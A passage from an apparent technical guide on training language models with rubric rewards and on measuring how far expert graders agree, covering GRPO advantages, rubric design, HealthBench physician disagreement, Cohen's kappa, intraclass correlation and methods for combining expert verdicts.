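Suppose the model wrote Reply A, Reply B and two others that only warn about bleeding and tell her to ring today. Those two earn 0.7 each. The group's mean is 0.6 and its standard deviation is about 0.23. Reply A's advantage is therefore +0.85, Reply B's is −1.71, and the other two replies get +0.43 each.

The training program then changes the model slightly, so that every fragment of Reply A becomes more likely in the same context and every fragment of Reply B becomes less likely, by an amount that depends on the advantage. GRPO also limits how much one round of updates can change the probability of any fragment. If A and B had been the only replies, their advantages would have been +1 and −1 however large the gap between their rewards, which is one reason to use bigger groups. Lyu and colleagues used groups of eight.

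All the fragments of a reply have the same advantage, so Reply B's useful question about black stools becomes less likely along with its dangerous advice to stop the warfarin. The model can learn to separate the two only from other replies, some of which will ask the question without giving that advice. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula that combines a rubric's criteria into one number before the model learns from them. The paper's claim that a rubric gives the training method feedback on which aspects of an answer need improvement is therefore true only indirectly.

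Dividing by the standard deviation can also turn a small grading mistake into a large update. Suppose all four replies deserve 0.7 but the grader wrongly gives one of them 0.8. That reply's advantage is +1.73, about twice the advantage Reply A received for being better. The wording of the criteria therefore matters a great deal, because a vague criterion produces this kind of mistake repeatedly.

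### How to write a rubric for training

Mehta and colleagues at Surge AI, which hires experts to write rubrics, describe a procedure for writing rubrics to be used as rewards.

The rubric's author begins by reading several models' answers to the task and restating what the user wants and why. In one example, a user asks for help improving their Spanish while fluently summarising a Spanish article about economics. An author who took the request literally might reward lists of beginners' vocabulary. A model trained on many such rubrics would learn to ignore the context of a request.

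The author then divides the task into criteria, each testing the smallest unit that still means something. Dividing it further lets wrong answers earn marks. If the right dose is 5 milligrams and separate criteria check the number and the unit, an answer of 5 grams would earn half the marks despite being a thousandfold overdose. Factual criteria should also contain the answer, so that a grader who doesn't know the subject can check a response against it. One of Gunjal and colleagues' criteria requires "about 150 mEq of sodium bicarbonate over the first 4 hours", which is much easier to grade than "the correct dose".

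Next, the author tests the automated grader on each criterion. They mark a sample answer by hand and check that the grader gives the same verdict. If it doesn't, they look for ambiguity in the criterion and reword it. They then edit the answer so the correct verdict changes, and check that the grader's verdict changes too. In the warfarin case, they could change "keep taking the warfarin" to "stop taking the warfarin". A grader that only looks for the word "warfarin" would pass the first check but fail the second.

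This testing can reveal problems the author would not have expected. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the grader counted the phrase "his heart" as a violation. The author reworded the criterion to specify poetic alliteration, meaning repeated stressed consonants at the start of words, and the grader then judged both versions correctly.

Finally, the author sets the difficulty by trying the task on a strong model and revising it until the model succeeds only some of the time, so that its replies earn different rewards. Having many criteria also spreads the rewards, because a reply that meets 28 of 30 earns more than one that meets 15, even though both fail the task as a whole. But a task that suits a strong model may be far too hard for the smaller model being trained, so it makes sense to check the spread of rewards on that model too.

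### What training on rubrics has achieved

In the version of their paper published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Gunjal and colleagues report gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. They measured these gains against models trained with a grader that simply rated each answer from 1 to 10. The gains are relative, so a rise in score from 20% to just over 26% would count as a 31% gain.

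Their smaller HealthBench experiment, the one in which imitation did badly, shows more clearly where the gains came from.

| What the model trained on | Score |
|---|---|
| Expert answers, by imitation | 20.4% |
| A grader's rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| The same rating, with a reference answer for comparison | 31.7% |
| A model-written rubric, drafted without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A human-written rubric | 34.8% |
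| A model-written rubric, drafted from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Plain rating without a reference answer was a weak baseline. When the grader could see a reference answer, rating did almost as well as a rubric drafted without one. Combining a rubric with a reference answer worked best, but much of the benefit seems to come from giving the grader some idea of what a good answer contains.

In another experiment, removing the weights did not lower the score (38.8% without them and 37.2% with them), while keeping only the essential criteria reduced it to 34.9%. Including enough criteria seems to have mattered more than weighting them precisely. But an average score would hardly change if one reply in a thousand gave fatal advice, and heavy negative weights are meant to penalise such replies. GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the main tests, so some of the improvement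 may be specific to that grader.

Mehta and colleagues tested rubrics that experts had written from scratch. Their dataset, ComplexConstraints, contains 1,000 prompts, each with 10 to 40 criteria. Most of the prompts are for professional writing and planning tasks such as scheduling. After training on about 900 of the prompts, a small model met 73.4% of the criteria on the held-out prompts, up from 57.9% before training. A model about 60 times larger scored 73.9% without this training.

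The model also improved on two instruction-following tests written by other teams. Its score rose from 28.2% to 36.6% on AdvancedIF and from 41.1% to 51.2% on MultiChallenge. The training prompts were all single requests, yet the largest gain was in remembering instructions over a long conversation, which rose from 23.6% to 45.7%. Mehta and colleagues suggest that both tasks depend on keeping track of many requirements at once. In a separate project, they report that a much larger model trained with expert rubrics improved from 25.4% to 36.8% on new tasks in a simulated company.

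The gains on other teams' tests are the best evidence here that rubric training teaches something general. But the ComplexConstraints figures come from a single training run. Also, no comparison model was trained on the same prompts with model-written rubrics, so the results show that these rubrics worked but not whether experts had to write them.

Surge AI and Scale AI, where Gunjal and colleagues work, both sell expert-made training data, so they also have a commercial interest in this evidence. Surge's results directly support its product. Scale's results are less helpful to a company that sells expert rubrics, because model-written rubrics did as well as human-written ones, but only when the model had a reference answer to draw on.

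### Who should write the criteria

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, found a much larger difference between human-written and model-written criteria. They took 1,147 pairs of answers that people had already ranked, choosing difficult pairs, such as those where the worse answer was longer or more neatly formatted. Annotators then wrote a rubric for each question without seeing the answers, so they couldn't tailor the criteria to the answer they preferred.

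Seven language models judged the pairs of answers, first with rubrics they had written themselves and then with the human-written ones. They picked the better answer 47% to 60% of the time with their own rubrics and 73% to 85% of the time with the human-written ones, a gap of 22 to 28 percentage points for each model. Extra computing didn't close the gap. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8% when it used 32 generated rubrics instead of four. By contrast, Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with only two human-written criteria per question.

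The models mostly failed to recognise what a question left out. One user asked, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric required the answer to ask for the missing rate. The model-written rubric checked the arithmetic, so it favoured an answer with a made-up rate of 3%. The difference was greatest on safety questions, where Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly less than 30% of the time with its own rubrics and about 90% of the time with human-written ones.

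The gap is probably smaller on everyday questions, since the team picked these pairs to be misleading. RubricBench also tests how well models judge answers, not how well they learn from the criteria. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with Gunjal and colleagues' finding that model-written rubrics trained a model as well as human-written ones. Reference answers probably explain most of the difference. The models in RubricBench wrote rubrics from the question alone, while Gunjal and colleagues' best rubrics came from a model that could read a reference answer. An expert who writes or approves such an answer has already decided what matters, so the model only has to turn the answer into a list of criteria.

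A reference answer doesn't prevent every mistake in a rubric. One question in Gunjal and colleagues' science collection mentions "immulcifiers", apparently a garbled form of "emulsifiers". The model-written rubric repeats the word in an important criterion, which calls for explaining what immulcifiers do. A chemist would probably have questioned the word.

A sensible compromise is for a model to draft the rubric and an expert to edit it. Lyu and colleagues tested this with 7,034 medical questions, each with two answers. Three physicians voted on the better answer, and GPT-5.1 drafted criteria to match their choice. One physician then suggested changes, and the team accepted a change only if a second physician agreed. Editing seems to help overall. The small model they trained scored 40.6% on HealthBench before training, 46.9% after training on the unedited drafts, and 51.0% after training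 on the edited rubrics. On a separate test of medical safety and ethics, however, training on the unedited drafts gave the higher score, 85.3% against 81.7%.

The physicians' work took 632 hours and cost $15,173, or about five and a half minutes and $2.16 per rubric. If that total includes the votes, each rubric involved at least five tasks, so the physicians spent about a minute per task. That is enough time to remove an obvious error, but not to think hard about what the draft has missed. On 200 training items in *RUBAS* (2026), a project on AI agent safety, a human-revised rubric was generally stricter than the versions written by three models. These revisions seem mainly to have tightened criteria that were too lenient or vague.

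Tkachenko and colleagues at Handshake AI try to improve a draft rubric before an expert sees it. Their method, Rubricon, first collects several answers from a strong model and a few from a weak one. A language model drafts five rubrics, and the program keeps the one whose criteria best separate the strong model's answers from the weak model's. It then looks for gaps in that rubric. For instance, one model writes an answer that meets every criterion, a second model looks for what the answer still lacks, and the program adds the missing points. Finally, it removes criteria that an evasive answer could meet and those that the weak model meets clearly more often than the strong one.

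The team tested the rubrics by using them to rank eight models' answers to each question, then comparing that ranking with the one from expert-written rubrics. The average rank correlation was 0.428, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The best rival method reached 0.393. On HealthBench, a model trained with Rubricon's rubrics scored 4.5% higher than one trained with the rival method's.

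These results improve on other automatic methods, but a correlation of 0.43 still leaves a lot of disagreement with the experts. The training test also didn't include a model trained on expert-written or expert-edited rubrics, so we can't tell from it what an expert would have added. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review the drafts. They expect this to take much less time than writing rubrics from scratch, but their experiments didn't measure editing time.

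Rubricon's last step could also remove some of the criteria that experts care about most. It relies on the strong model's answers being better than the weak model's. If the strong model tends to guess a missing interest rate while the weak one asks for it, the program would delete the criterion that rewards asking.

Having a model draft the rubric and an expert edit it is therefore a reasonable default for ordinary questions, especially when the model has an expert's answer to work from. The main danger is that the expert will correct the drafted criteria without noticing that others are missing. In RubricBench, rubrics from five automatic methods contained only 26% to 54% of the human-written criteria. Experts can reduce this risk by writing down, before they open the draft, the two or three things an answer must do. For safety questions, and for questions that are impossible or incomplete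 as asked, it is better for experts to write the whole rubric.

### Written criticism

Because written criticism is hard to turn into a number, developers often have a model revise the answer to address the criticism, then train on the revision. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of these methods, describes each training example as a task, a criticism and a revised answer. Early methods trained only on the revised answer. Some later ones also include the criticism, so that the model learns how a comment leads to a correction. The survey warns that such a model may also learn to follow criticism that is wrong.

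In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) used criticism to make better rankings. Annotators marked the passages they liked or disliked in a model's answers and gave their reasons, mostly by ticking items on a list. The same model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time. Each new version counted as better than the one before it, so 277 answers produced 1,303 ranked pairs.

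Human judges compared the resulting model with one trained on ordinary rankings. The team reports the results as Elo ratings, which are used in chess and are a rescaled version of the Bradley–Terry score. The model trained on rewrites scored 1634 and the one trained on rankings 1465, so judges would prefer the first about 73% of the time. With only 263 comparisons among seven models, the real gap could be as small as four points. A model trained only to imitate the final rewrites scored 1377, no better than the untrained model's 1383. The criticism was useful mainly because it gave the model pairs of worse and better versions to learn from.

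Estimates of the extra time needed to record reasons vary widely. CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators took 455 seconds to mark up and rank a pair of answers, only 9% longer than the 419 seconds they took to rank a pair without markup. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), evaluators took less than a minute to judge an item and then nearly five minutes more to talk through their reasons. The tasks probably explain the difference. CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators already had to read two long answers closely and could mark faults as they went, whereas the evaluators in *PERSONAJUDGE* made a quick choice first and had to reconstruct their reasons afterwards. A developer who wants experts' reasons should therefore collect them while the experts are reading. Some teams also collect new criticism at intervals as the model changes. Ye and Benton did this in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online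 Natural Language Feedback* (2026), using a stronger model in place of the expert.

CH-Wang and colleagues worked with restaurant reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and AI papers, where a small model can usually understand a complaint about the text, but it may not in law or medicine. If a lawyer writes that a clause shifts the burden of proof to the client, the model may change the wording but leave the burden on the client. Training would then treat the new version as an improvement. Before using the rewrites, the developer should have the lawyer check that a sample of them fixes the problem.

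## Measuring how far experts agree

Before training a grader on an expert's verdicts, a developer needs to know whether other experts would have given the same ones. If two cardiologists often disagree about the same answers, a model that learns from one will make what the other considers mistakes. An agreement study measures how often experts disagree, and it costs far less than a full set of training data.

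### How to run an agreement study

Two or more experts judge the same items without seeing one another's verdicts. They should have the same instructions and time limits as in the real project, because experts who can spend an hour on each answer may agree much more than they would with five minutes.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a sound design. Three senior physicians judged a model's answers against a rubric, on three questions from each of 53 conditions. None had helped to write the rubric, and none saw the others' verdicts or the automated grader's. The researchers compared each physician with the other two, and a fourth physician decided any criterion on which those two disagreed. Excluding the people who wrote the rubric makes sense because they remember what they meant by a vague criterion, and later users have to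 guess.

The study should also repeat some items without warning, to measure how often experts disagree with themselves. The gap between readings has to be long enough for them to forget the item. In *Diagnostic Reproducibility* (2017), pathologists read the same 60 breast biopsies twice, at least nine months apart. The pathologist in *Early identification of neoadjuvant therapy non-response via multimodal immune-imaging biomarkers* waited eight weeks. A developer with less time can repeat items after two or three weeks in a new order, but memory may then make the experts look more consistent than they are.

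The team should report agreement separately for each kind of case, such as emergencies, routine questions and borderline answers. Experts agree easily about clear cases, so a set with many of them will have high overall agreement even if the experts disagree about the dangerous ones.

### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

Suppose two physicians each grade the same 100 answers as a pass or a fail.

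| | Second physician passes | Second physician fails |
|---|---|---|
| First physician passes | 70 | 11 |
| First physician fails | 11 | 8 |

They agree on 78 of the 100 answers, so their percentage agreement is 78%. But each of them passes 81 answers, and two people who pass that many would agree most of the time by chance. If both handed out their passes at random, they would both pass an answer 65.6% of the time (0.81 × 0.81) and both fail it 3.6% of the time (0.19 × 0.19), which adds up to about 69% agreement.

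Cohen's kappa measures how far the experts got beyond chance, as a share of the distance they could have gone:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here the chance-corrected agreement is (0.78 − 0.69) / (1 − 0.69), or about 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The figure is so low because, as the table shows, both physicians failed only 8 of the 30 answers that at least one of them failed. That should concern a developer who wants to catch bad answers, even though the physicians agreed on 78% of all the answers.

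Real studies produce the same pattern. In *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders*, 60 people had a structured psychiatric interview twice. The two interviews gave the same result for social anxiety disorder in 80% of them and for major depression in 90%, but the kappas were much further apart, at 0.29 and 0.77. Of the 16 people who received the social anxiety diagnosis at least once, only four received it both times.

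A higher percentage of agreement can come with a lower kappa. In *Towards a New Standard*, two pathologists agreed 98.6% of the time on whether a breast specimen was suitable for examination, with a kappa of 0.651. They agreed slightly less often, 97.3% of the time, on whether it contained a tumour, but the kappa was 0.942. Kappa depends heavily on how common each verdict is. If the two physicians in the table had still agreed on 78 answers but each passed only half of the 100, their kappa would have been 0.56. Comparing kappas from sets with very different pass rates is therefore risky, and a good report includes the full table of counts.

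Kappa is also imprecise in small studies. With 100 answers, the 95% confidence interval around 0.29 runs from about 0.02 to 0.55, so the physicians' agreement might be barely better than chance or fairly strong. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013), a large test of psychiatric diagnoses, required a standard error below 0.1. In this example, that would take about 180 answers.

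Readers need the number because researchers describe similar kappas with different adjectives. The DSM-5 researchers called a kappa between 0.40 and 0.59 "good". *Psychometric evaluation of a DSM-5-based semi-structured parent interview for externalizing disorders* uses a different scale and describes kappas of 0.44 to 0.52 as "moderate". With more than two experts, a percentage also depends on whether it measures agreement among all of them or between pairs. In *Development and validation of a supervised deep learning algorithm*, three pathologists' verdicts on lung cancer samples were unanimous 62% of the time, but any two of the pathologists agreed 75% of the time.

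### Measures for scores and larger groups

Cohen's kappa fits two experts who both sort every item into categories. Other kinds of data need other measures.

| Measure | When it fits |
|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Any set of categories, but always alongside a measure that allows for chance |
| Cohen's kappa | Two experts, both judging every item, with categories such as pass and fail |
| Weighted kappa | The same, when the categories have an order, so that "mild" against "severe" is a worse mismatch than "mild" against "moderate" |
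| Intraclass correlation | Numerical scores, such as marks out of 100 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Several experts who each judge only some of the items, on any kind of scale |

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the items themselves:

Intraclass correlation = variance between items / total variance

The figure is close to 1 if lawyers' marks for a set of contracts vary mostly because some contracts are better than others, and close to 0 if they vary mostly because the lawyers mark differently. It can also be low because all the contracts are about equally good, which leaves little variation for the lawyers to detect.

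The intraclass correlation has two main versions, and a report should name the one it uses. Suppose two lawyers mark the same contracts, and one always gives ten marks fewer than the other. The consistency version ignores this difference because both lawyers put the contracts in the same order. The absolute-agreement version counts it as disagreement. A developer who only needs to rank answers can use the consistency version, but one who sets a pass mark of 70 needs the absolute-agreement version.

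The average of several experts' scores is more reliable than a single expert's score. If the intraclass correlation for one expert is r, it is kr / (1 + (k − 1)r) for the average of k experts. For example, if r is 0.40, the intraclass correlation is 0.67 for the average of three experts and 0.77 for the average of five. The formula assumes that the experts' errors are independent, so it overstates reliability when the experts have all learned the same mistake.

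Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement in the data with the disagreement that chance would produce:

Alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

For the two physicians above, alpha also comes to 0.29. Its main advantage is that it can handle missing judgements. In a large project, hundreds of experts may each judge a different handful of items, and alpha can use all of their verdicts. It also works with ordered categories and numerical scores, once the analyst has chosen how to measure the distance between two categories or scores.

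Studies of automated graders often also use macro F1. *ClinConsensus* (2026) explains how it works for criteria that an answer either meets or doesn't. The analyst treats one set of verdicts as correct, calculates an F1 score for "met" and another for "not met", and averages the two. For "met", F1 is twice the number of joint "met" verdicts, divided by that doubled number plus the number of disagreements. The two physicians would get 0.86 for passes and 0.42 for fails, so their macro F1 is 0.64. Because both verdicts count equally, a grader can't do well by passing almost everything. Random guessing at the physicians' pass rate would give about 0.50, so a macro F1 of 0.70 is only about 0.20 better than guessing.

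### Level, pattern and occasion noise

An agreement figure doesn't show why experts disagree. In the book *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein divide unwanted variation in judgements into several kinds, which *Precision in the Face of Noise* summarises for cancer doctors.

Level noise is a consistent difference in strictness, as when one physician passes 85% of a set of answers and another passes 70% of the same set. Pattern noise is a difference in how experts respond to particular cases. One physician may fail any answer that omits a drug interaction, while another tolerates the omission but fails answers that sound alarming, and the two could still have the same pass rate. Occasion noise is the part of pattern noise that comes from temporary circumstances such as tiredness. A tired physician might fail an answer on Friday that she passed on Tuesday.

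The book's formula for error adds these kinds of noise to bias, which is the average error that the experts share:

Mean squared error = bias² + level noise² + pattern noise²

An agreement study can measure the noise but not the bias, such as the cardiologists' mistaken trust in drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats.

The developer can measure level noise by comparing the experts' pass rates on the same items, and occasion noise by showing each expert some items twice. Suppose physicians change 15% of their verdicts when they see the same answer again. Two physicians with the same standard would then disagree about 15% of the time, if their changes of mind were independent. If they actually disagree 22% of the time, only about seven points come from lasting differences between them. Rewriting the criteria might reduce those seven points. Shorter sessions or several verdicts per answer are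 more likely to reduce the other fifteen.

Few people have measured how far experts agree in medicine. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* screened about 2,000 papers and found 14 relevant studies, none of which discussed noise directly.

### How far HealthBench's physicians agreed

OpenAI published individual physicians' verdicts for HealthBench, the medical test described earlier, so anyone can check how far the physicians agreed. The 262 physicians who wrote the test's criteria came from 60 countries. Each criterion carries points, from −10 for the worst faults to +10 for the most important content. According to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a guide to running the test, about 39% of the criteria concern completeness and 33% accuracy. Others cover things like clear communication.

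Most of the criteria each apply to only one conversation, but 34 "consensus criteria", which physicians had agreed were important, describe broader behaviour such as recognising an emergency. OpenAI had physicians grade models' answers against these 34, marking each criterion as met or not met. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) counts 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion. Two to five physicians graded each case.

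The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. They marked the criterion as met 77.0% of the time, so they would agree about 65% of the time by chance, and their kappa is only about 0.36. These figures are close to those in the worked example. Macro F1 between physicians ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 across the test's seven themes. Borgohain and Mariathas also quote a range of 55% to 75% for agreement between physicians, which seems to match macro F1 better than the share of cases on which they agreed.

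This agreement is low for criteria that physicians had already endorsed. They could agree that an emergency patient should be told to go to hospital and still disagree about whether a particular answer made this clear enough.

OpenAI's automated grader, the language model GPT-4.1, reached a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians' verdicts. The DAIR.AI Academy's summary of *HealthBench* places the grader between the 51st and 88th percentile of physicians, depending on the theme, so it agreed with the other physicians at least as well as a typical physician did. *MeditronFO* (2026) repeated the comparison with a newer grader, Google's Gemma-4-31B, which scored 0.698, compared with 0.672 for the physicians.

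Two graders can agree with physicians about equally well and still give very different scores. OpenAI reported 22.8% for its open model gpt-oss-120b on the 1,000 hardest conversations, using GPT-4.1 as the grader. The MeditronFO team ran the same model at the same setting but graded it with Gemma, and got 34.4%. They attribute the difference to the graders. Gemma was stricter than GPT-4.1 on the consensus criteria but more lenient on the criteria for single conversations, which the physicians' re-grading didn't cover.

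In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) tested agreement on criteria for single conversations. They adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan, and two physicians independently judged a model's answers. The physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 items, with a kappa of 0.51 and an F1 of 0.756. The research group then settled their disagreements. Nine automated graders matched the settled verdicts with F1 scores between 0.795 and 0.851, so all nine seem to have done better than the physicians.

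But that comparison measures the graders against the settled verdicts and the physicians against each other. Against the settled verdicts, the two physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898, higher than any grader. Their scores are also somewhat inflated, because wherever the two agreed, their verdict became the settled one. The fairest reading is that the best graders matched the settled verdicts nearly as well as a single physician did.

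Hisada and colleagues also found faults in the original criteria that no agreement statistic would reveal. One rubric awarded 7 points for stopping a medication and deducted 10 for the same thing. The score would be meaningless even if two physicians agreed perfectly that an answer recommended stopping the drug.

### Where the disagreement came from

Borgohain and Mariathas used a statistical model to estimate how much of the variation in HealthBench's "met" and "not met" verdicts was associated with differences between physicians and how much with differences between criteria.

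| Source | Share of variance in verdicts |
|---|---|
| The physician | 2.4% |
| The criterion | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 81.8% |

The physician's share, which corresponds to level noise, is small. Seven physicians stood out from the rest, but removing their verdicts lowered the rate of disputed cases by only 0.06 percentage points. A developer with similar data would gain little by looking for harsh or lenient graders.

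The criterion's share mostly shows that some criteria are easier to meet than others, which isn't disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas modelled disagreement itself, the criterion explained 3.6% to 6.9% of it.

They interpret the remaining 81.8% of the variance as pattern noise and occasion noise combined. This overstates the noise, because their model has no term for the individual case and so counts real differences between good and bad answers in the remainder. Pairs of physicians gave different verdicts about 22% of the time. For yes-or-no verdicts, the variance due to disagreement is half that rate, or 0.11. The total variance was 0.18, so by this rough calculation disagreement accounts for about 60% of it. The other 20 points or so of the remainder reflect differences between answers, which physicians tended to agree on.

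It was very hard to predict which cases physicians would disagree on. No two medical specialties differed reliably in how often physicians disagreed. A model that used features such as the answer's length did only slightly better than chance, and one based on the meaning of the text did no better than chance.

In a separate exercise, physicians labelled some of the questions by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Missing information was one of the few things that made a clear difference to how far experts agreed.

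| Kind of question | Cases disputed |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Medical uncertainty only | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

The odds of a dispute were 2.55 times as high when the question lacked context or was ambiguous as when it contained no uncertainty. Real medical uncertainty made almost no difference, with an odds ratio of 1.01, though the confidence interval (0.82 to 1.25) is consistent with a modest effect. This may be because physicians can agree that an answer should include a statement that the science is unsettled. But if the daughter in the warfarin example doesn't say how much ibuprofen her father took, one physician may accept general advice while another fails any answer that doesn't include a question about the dose.

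The kind of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disputes, so supplying the missing facts would leave most of the disagreement in place. Questions with missing information may also have had different criteria, which could account for part of the gap. Even so, the result suggests that a developer could easily reduce some of the disagreement by adding the missing facts to the question or stating in the criterion whether the answer has to ask for them. The second option is better if real users often leave such facts out, since a test with only complete questions would be easier than the real job.

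HealthBench can't show how much of the disagreement is occasion noise, because no physician graded the same case twice. It also can't show how contested any one case is, because 94.1% of the cases had exactly two graders. Two physicians will agree half the time on a case that would split physicians evenly, and they will disagree 18% of the time on one where only one physician in ten would dissent. A single dispute could therefore come from a badly worded criterion, a borderline answer or a lapse in attention. Having ten physicians judge each of 200 cases would be a better way to find out why experts disagree than having two judge each of 1,000, although both take 2,000 verdicts.

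### Agreement in breast pathology and psychiatry

Physicians also disagree in ordinary medical work. In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015), 115 pathologists each read 60 biopsies, one slide per patient. Three leading specialists had separately read all 240 biopsies in the study, then met to agree on a diagnosis for each, which served as the reference standard.

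| Reference diagnosis | Pathologists who agreed with it |
|---|---|
| Invasive cancer | 96% |
| Benign, without atypia | 87% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts) | 84% |
| Atypia (abnormal cells that aren't cancer but raise the risk of it) | 48% |
| All biopsies | 75.3% |

The overall figure is slightly lower than the 77.5% of HealthBench cases on which physicians agreed, but it represents better agreement because the pathologists chose among four categories and would have agreed less often by chance. Their kappa is about 0.66. The study also compared them with a panel's settled diagnosis instead of with one another, which made agreement easier. But Elmore and colleagues deliberately included many difficult biopsies and gave the pathologists no shared definitions, both of which probably lowered the figure.

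Even the three specialists gave the same diagnosis for only 75% of the biopsies before they met. When their final diagnosis was atypia, their individual diagnoses had matched it 80% of the time.

Pathologists who read the same slides again often changed their diagnosis, especially for atypia. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* gives self-agreement rates of 92% for invasive cancer, 84% for carcinoma in situ and 53% for atypia. These are close to the rates at which pathologists agreed with the specialists, which suggests that much of the disagreement about atypia comes from individual pathologists judging borderline slides differently on different occasions (occasion noise). A meeting about standards would probably not remove this noise.

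Experts can be far more consistent on a narrower task. In *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer*, pathologists learned to estimate whether a protein appeared in at least 1% of tumour cells. When they scored the same samples twice, they gave the same answer 95.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.87. But they scored only 15 samples and saw them again the next day, so some may have remembered their answers.

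Psychiatrists must rely on what the patient tells them, because they have no slide to look at. In the DSM-5 field trials, at 11 medical centres in the United States and Canada, two clinicians interviewed the same patient on separate occasions without knowing any earlier diagnosis. Agreement was high for some conditions, with a kappa of 0.78 for major neurocognitive disorder, which includes dementia, and 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder. Kappa was only 0.28 for major depression, one of the most common diagnoses in psychiatry, and about zero for mixed anxiety-depressive disorder, a proposed new diagnosis.

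Agreement also varied between hospitals. The kappa for bipolar I disorder was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 at the University of Texas at San Antonio. An agreement figure from one group of experts may therefore not hold for another, even when both use the same written criteria.

Many patients had several conditions at once, which may explain part of the disagreement about depression. One clinician might diagnose both post-traumatic stress disorder and depression, while another decides that the stress disorder accounts for all the symptoms. They disagree only about the depression, and may have heard the same story. Rubrics with overlapping criteria can cause similar disagreement, because one expert will penalise a fault under "accuracy" and another will penalise the same fault under "safety".

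Asking every patient the same questions seems to increase agreement on diagnoses. The structured interview described above produced a kappa of 0.77 for major depression, although the people interviewed may have been easier to diagnose.

### What disagreement does to a test score

If experts disagree, even a perfect system can't get a perfect score. Suppose physicians are each right about 85% of yes-or-no questions, and their mistakes are independent. The table shows how three systems would score against one physician's verdicts and against the majority verdict of three physicians.

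| System's true accuracy | Score against one physician | Score against the majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85.0% | 93.9% |
| 95% | 81.5% | 89.5% |
| 85% | 74.5% | 80.7% |

The perfect system loses 15 points when it is scored against one physician's verdicts, because it is right when the physician is wrong. This scoring also shrinks real differences between systems. A five-point difference in accuracy becomes 3.5 points, so the developer needs more questions to detect it. A score of 85% is hard to interpret unless the reader knows whose verdicts the tester treated as correct.

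Borgohain and Mariathas describe disagreement among physicians as a ceiling on a grader's score. That ceiling is higher than the rate at which physicians agree with one another. In the table, two physicians would agree with each other 74.5% of the time, and the perfect system agrees with each of them 85% of the time. On HealthBench, a grader that matched every undisputed verdict and sided with one physician in each split would agree with individual physicians about 89% of the time, while the physicians agree with one another 77.5% of the time. A system that scores above the experts' own agreement rate may simply be more consistent than they are, and hasn't necessarily cheated or surpassed them.

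A developer can make a system's score easier to interpret by testing a few experts against the same reference standard and reporting their scores alongside it. Reporting disputed and undisputed cases separately also helps, because a wrong answer on an undisputed case is probably a mistake, while one on a disputed case may match what some of the experts said.

The calculation assumes that each question has a right answer. The experts' errors make it harder to measure how often the system finds that answer, but they don't limit what the system can do. If the experts share a mistake, a system that avoids it will score lower against all of them. Elmore and colleagues acknowledge that there is no evidence that their specialists' diagnoses predict patient outcomes better than the other pathologists' do. A system trained on data about which women later developed cancer might predict the disease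 better than either group, yet score badly against the panel's diagnoses of atypia.

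## Settling or preserving disagreement among experts

Agreement studies measure how often experts disagree, but most training methods need a single verdict or score for each answer. How a developer should arrive at one depends on why the experts disagree. If one physician overlooked a dose, a colleague can point it out. But if two physicians read an answer equally carefully and disagree about how cautious a chatbot should be, a majority vote doesn't prove either of them right.

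| Method | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | The experts are about equally good and make different mistakes |
| Averaging | The same, but for numerical scores |
| Weighting by accuracy | Some experts are clearly better than others, and there is evidence of which |
| Adjudication | One expert may have noticed something that the others would accept once they saw it |
| Delphi (written rounds) | The same, but a meeting is impractical or senior members would dominate it |
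| Keeping the disagreement | The experts noticed the same things but apply different standards |

### Majority votes and averages

A majority vote works well when experts are equally skilled. In the previous section's example, three physicians who were each right 85% of the time reached a majority verdict that was right 93.9% of the time. But it works badly when their skill varies. If one physician is right 95% of the time and two others 65%, the majority is right in only about 85% of cases, ten points worse than the best physician alone.

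Averaging has the same weakness, and it also leaves scores dependent on how strict each marker is. If different lawyers mark different contracts, a contract may get a low score only because a strict lawyer marked it. Subtracting each lawyer's average mark from their scores first removes most of this effect, provided the lawyers received similar contracts. GRPO, the training method described earlier, avoids the problem if the same experts score every reply in a group, because it uses only the differences between those replies' scores.

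An average also hides how far apart the experts were. Scores of 3 and 3 have the same average as scores of 1 and 5, so the developer should always store the individual scores.

### The Dawid–Skene method

Suppose Dr Ahmed is right about 95% of replies, and Dr Brown and Dr Clark about 65% each. Half of all replies are unsafe. Dr Ahmed calls a certain reply unsafe, and the other two call it safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance of seeing these three verdicts is:

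- 0.95 × 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.116 if the reply is unsafe
- 0.05 × 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.021 if the reply is safe

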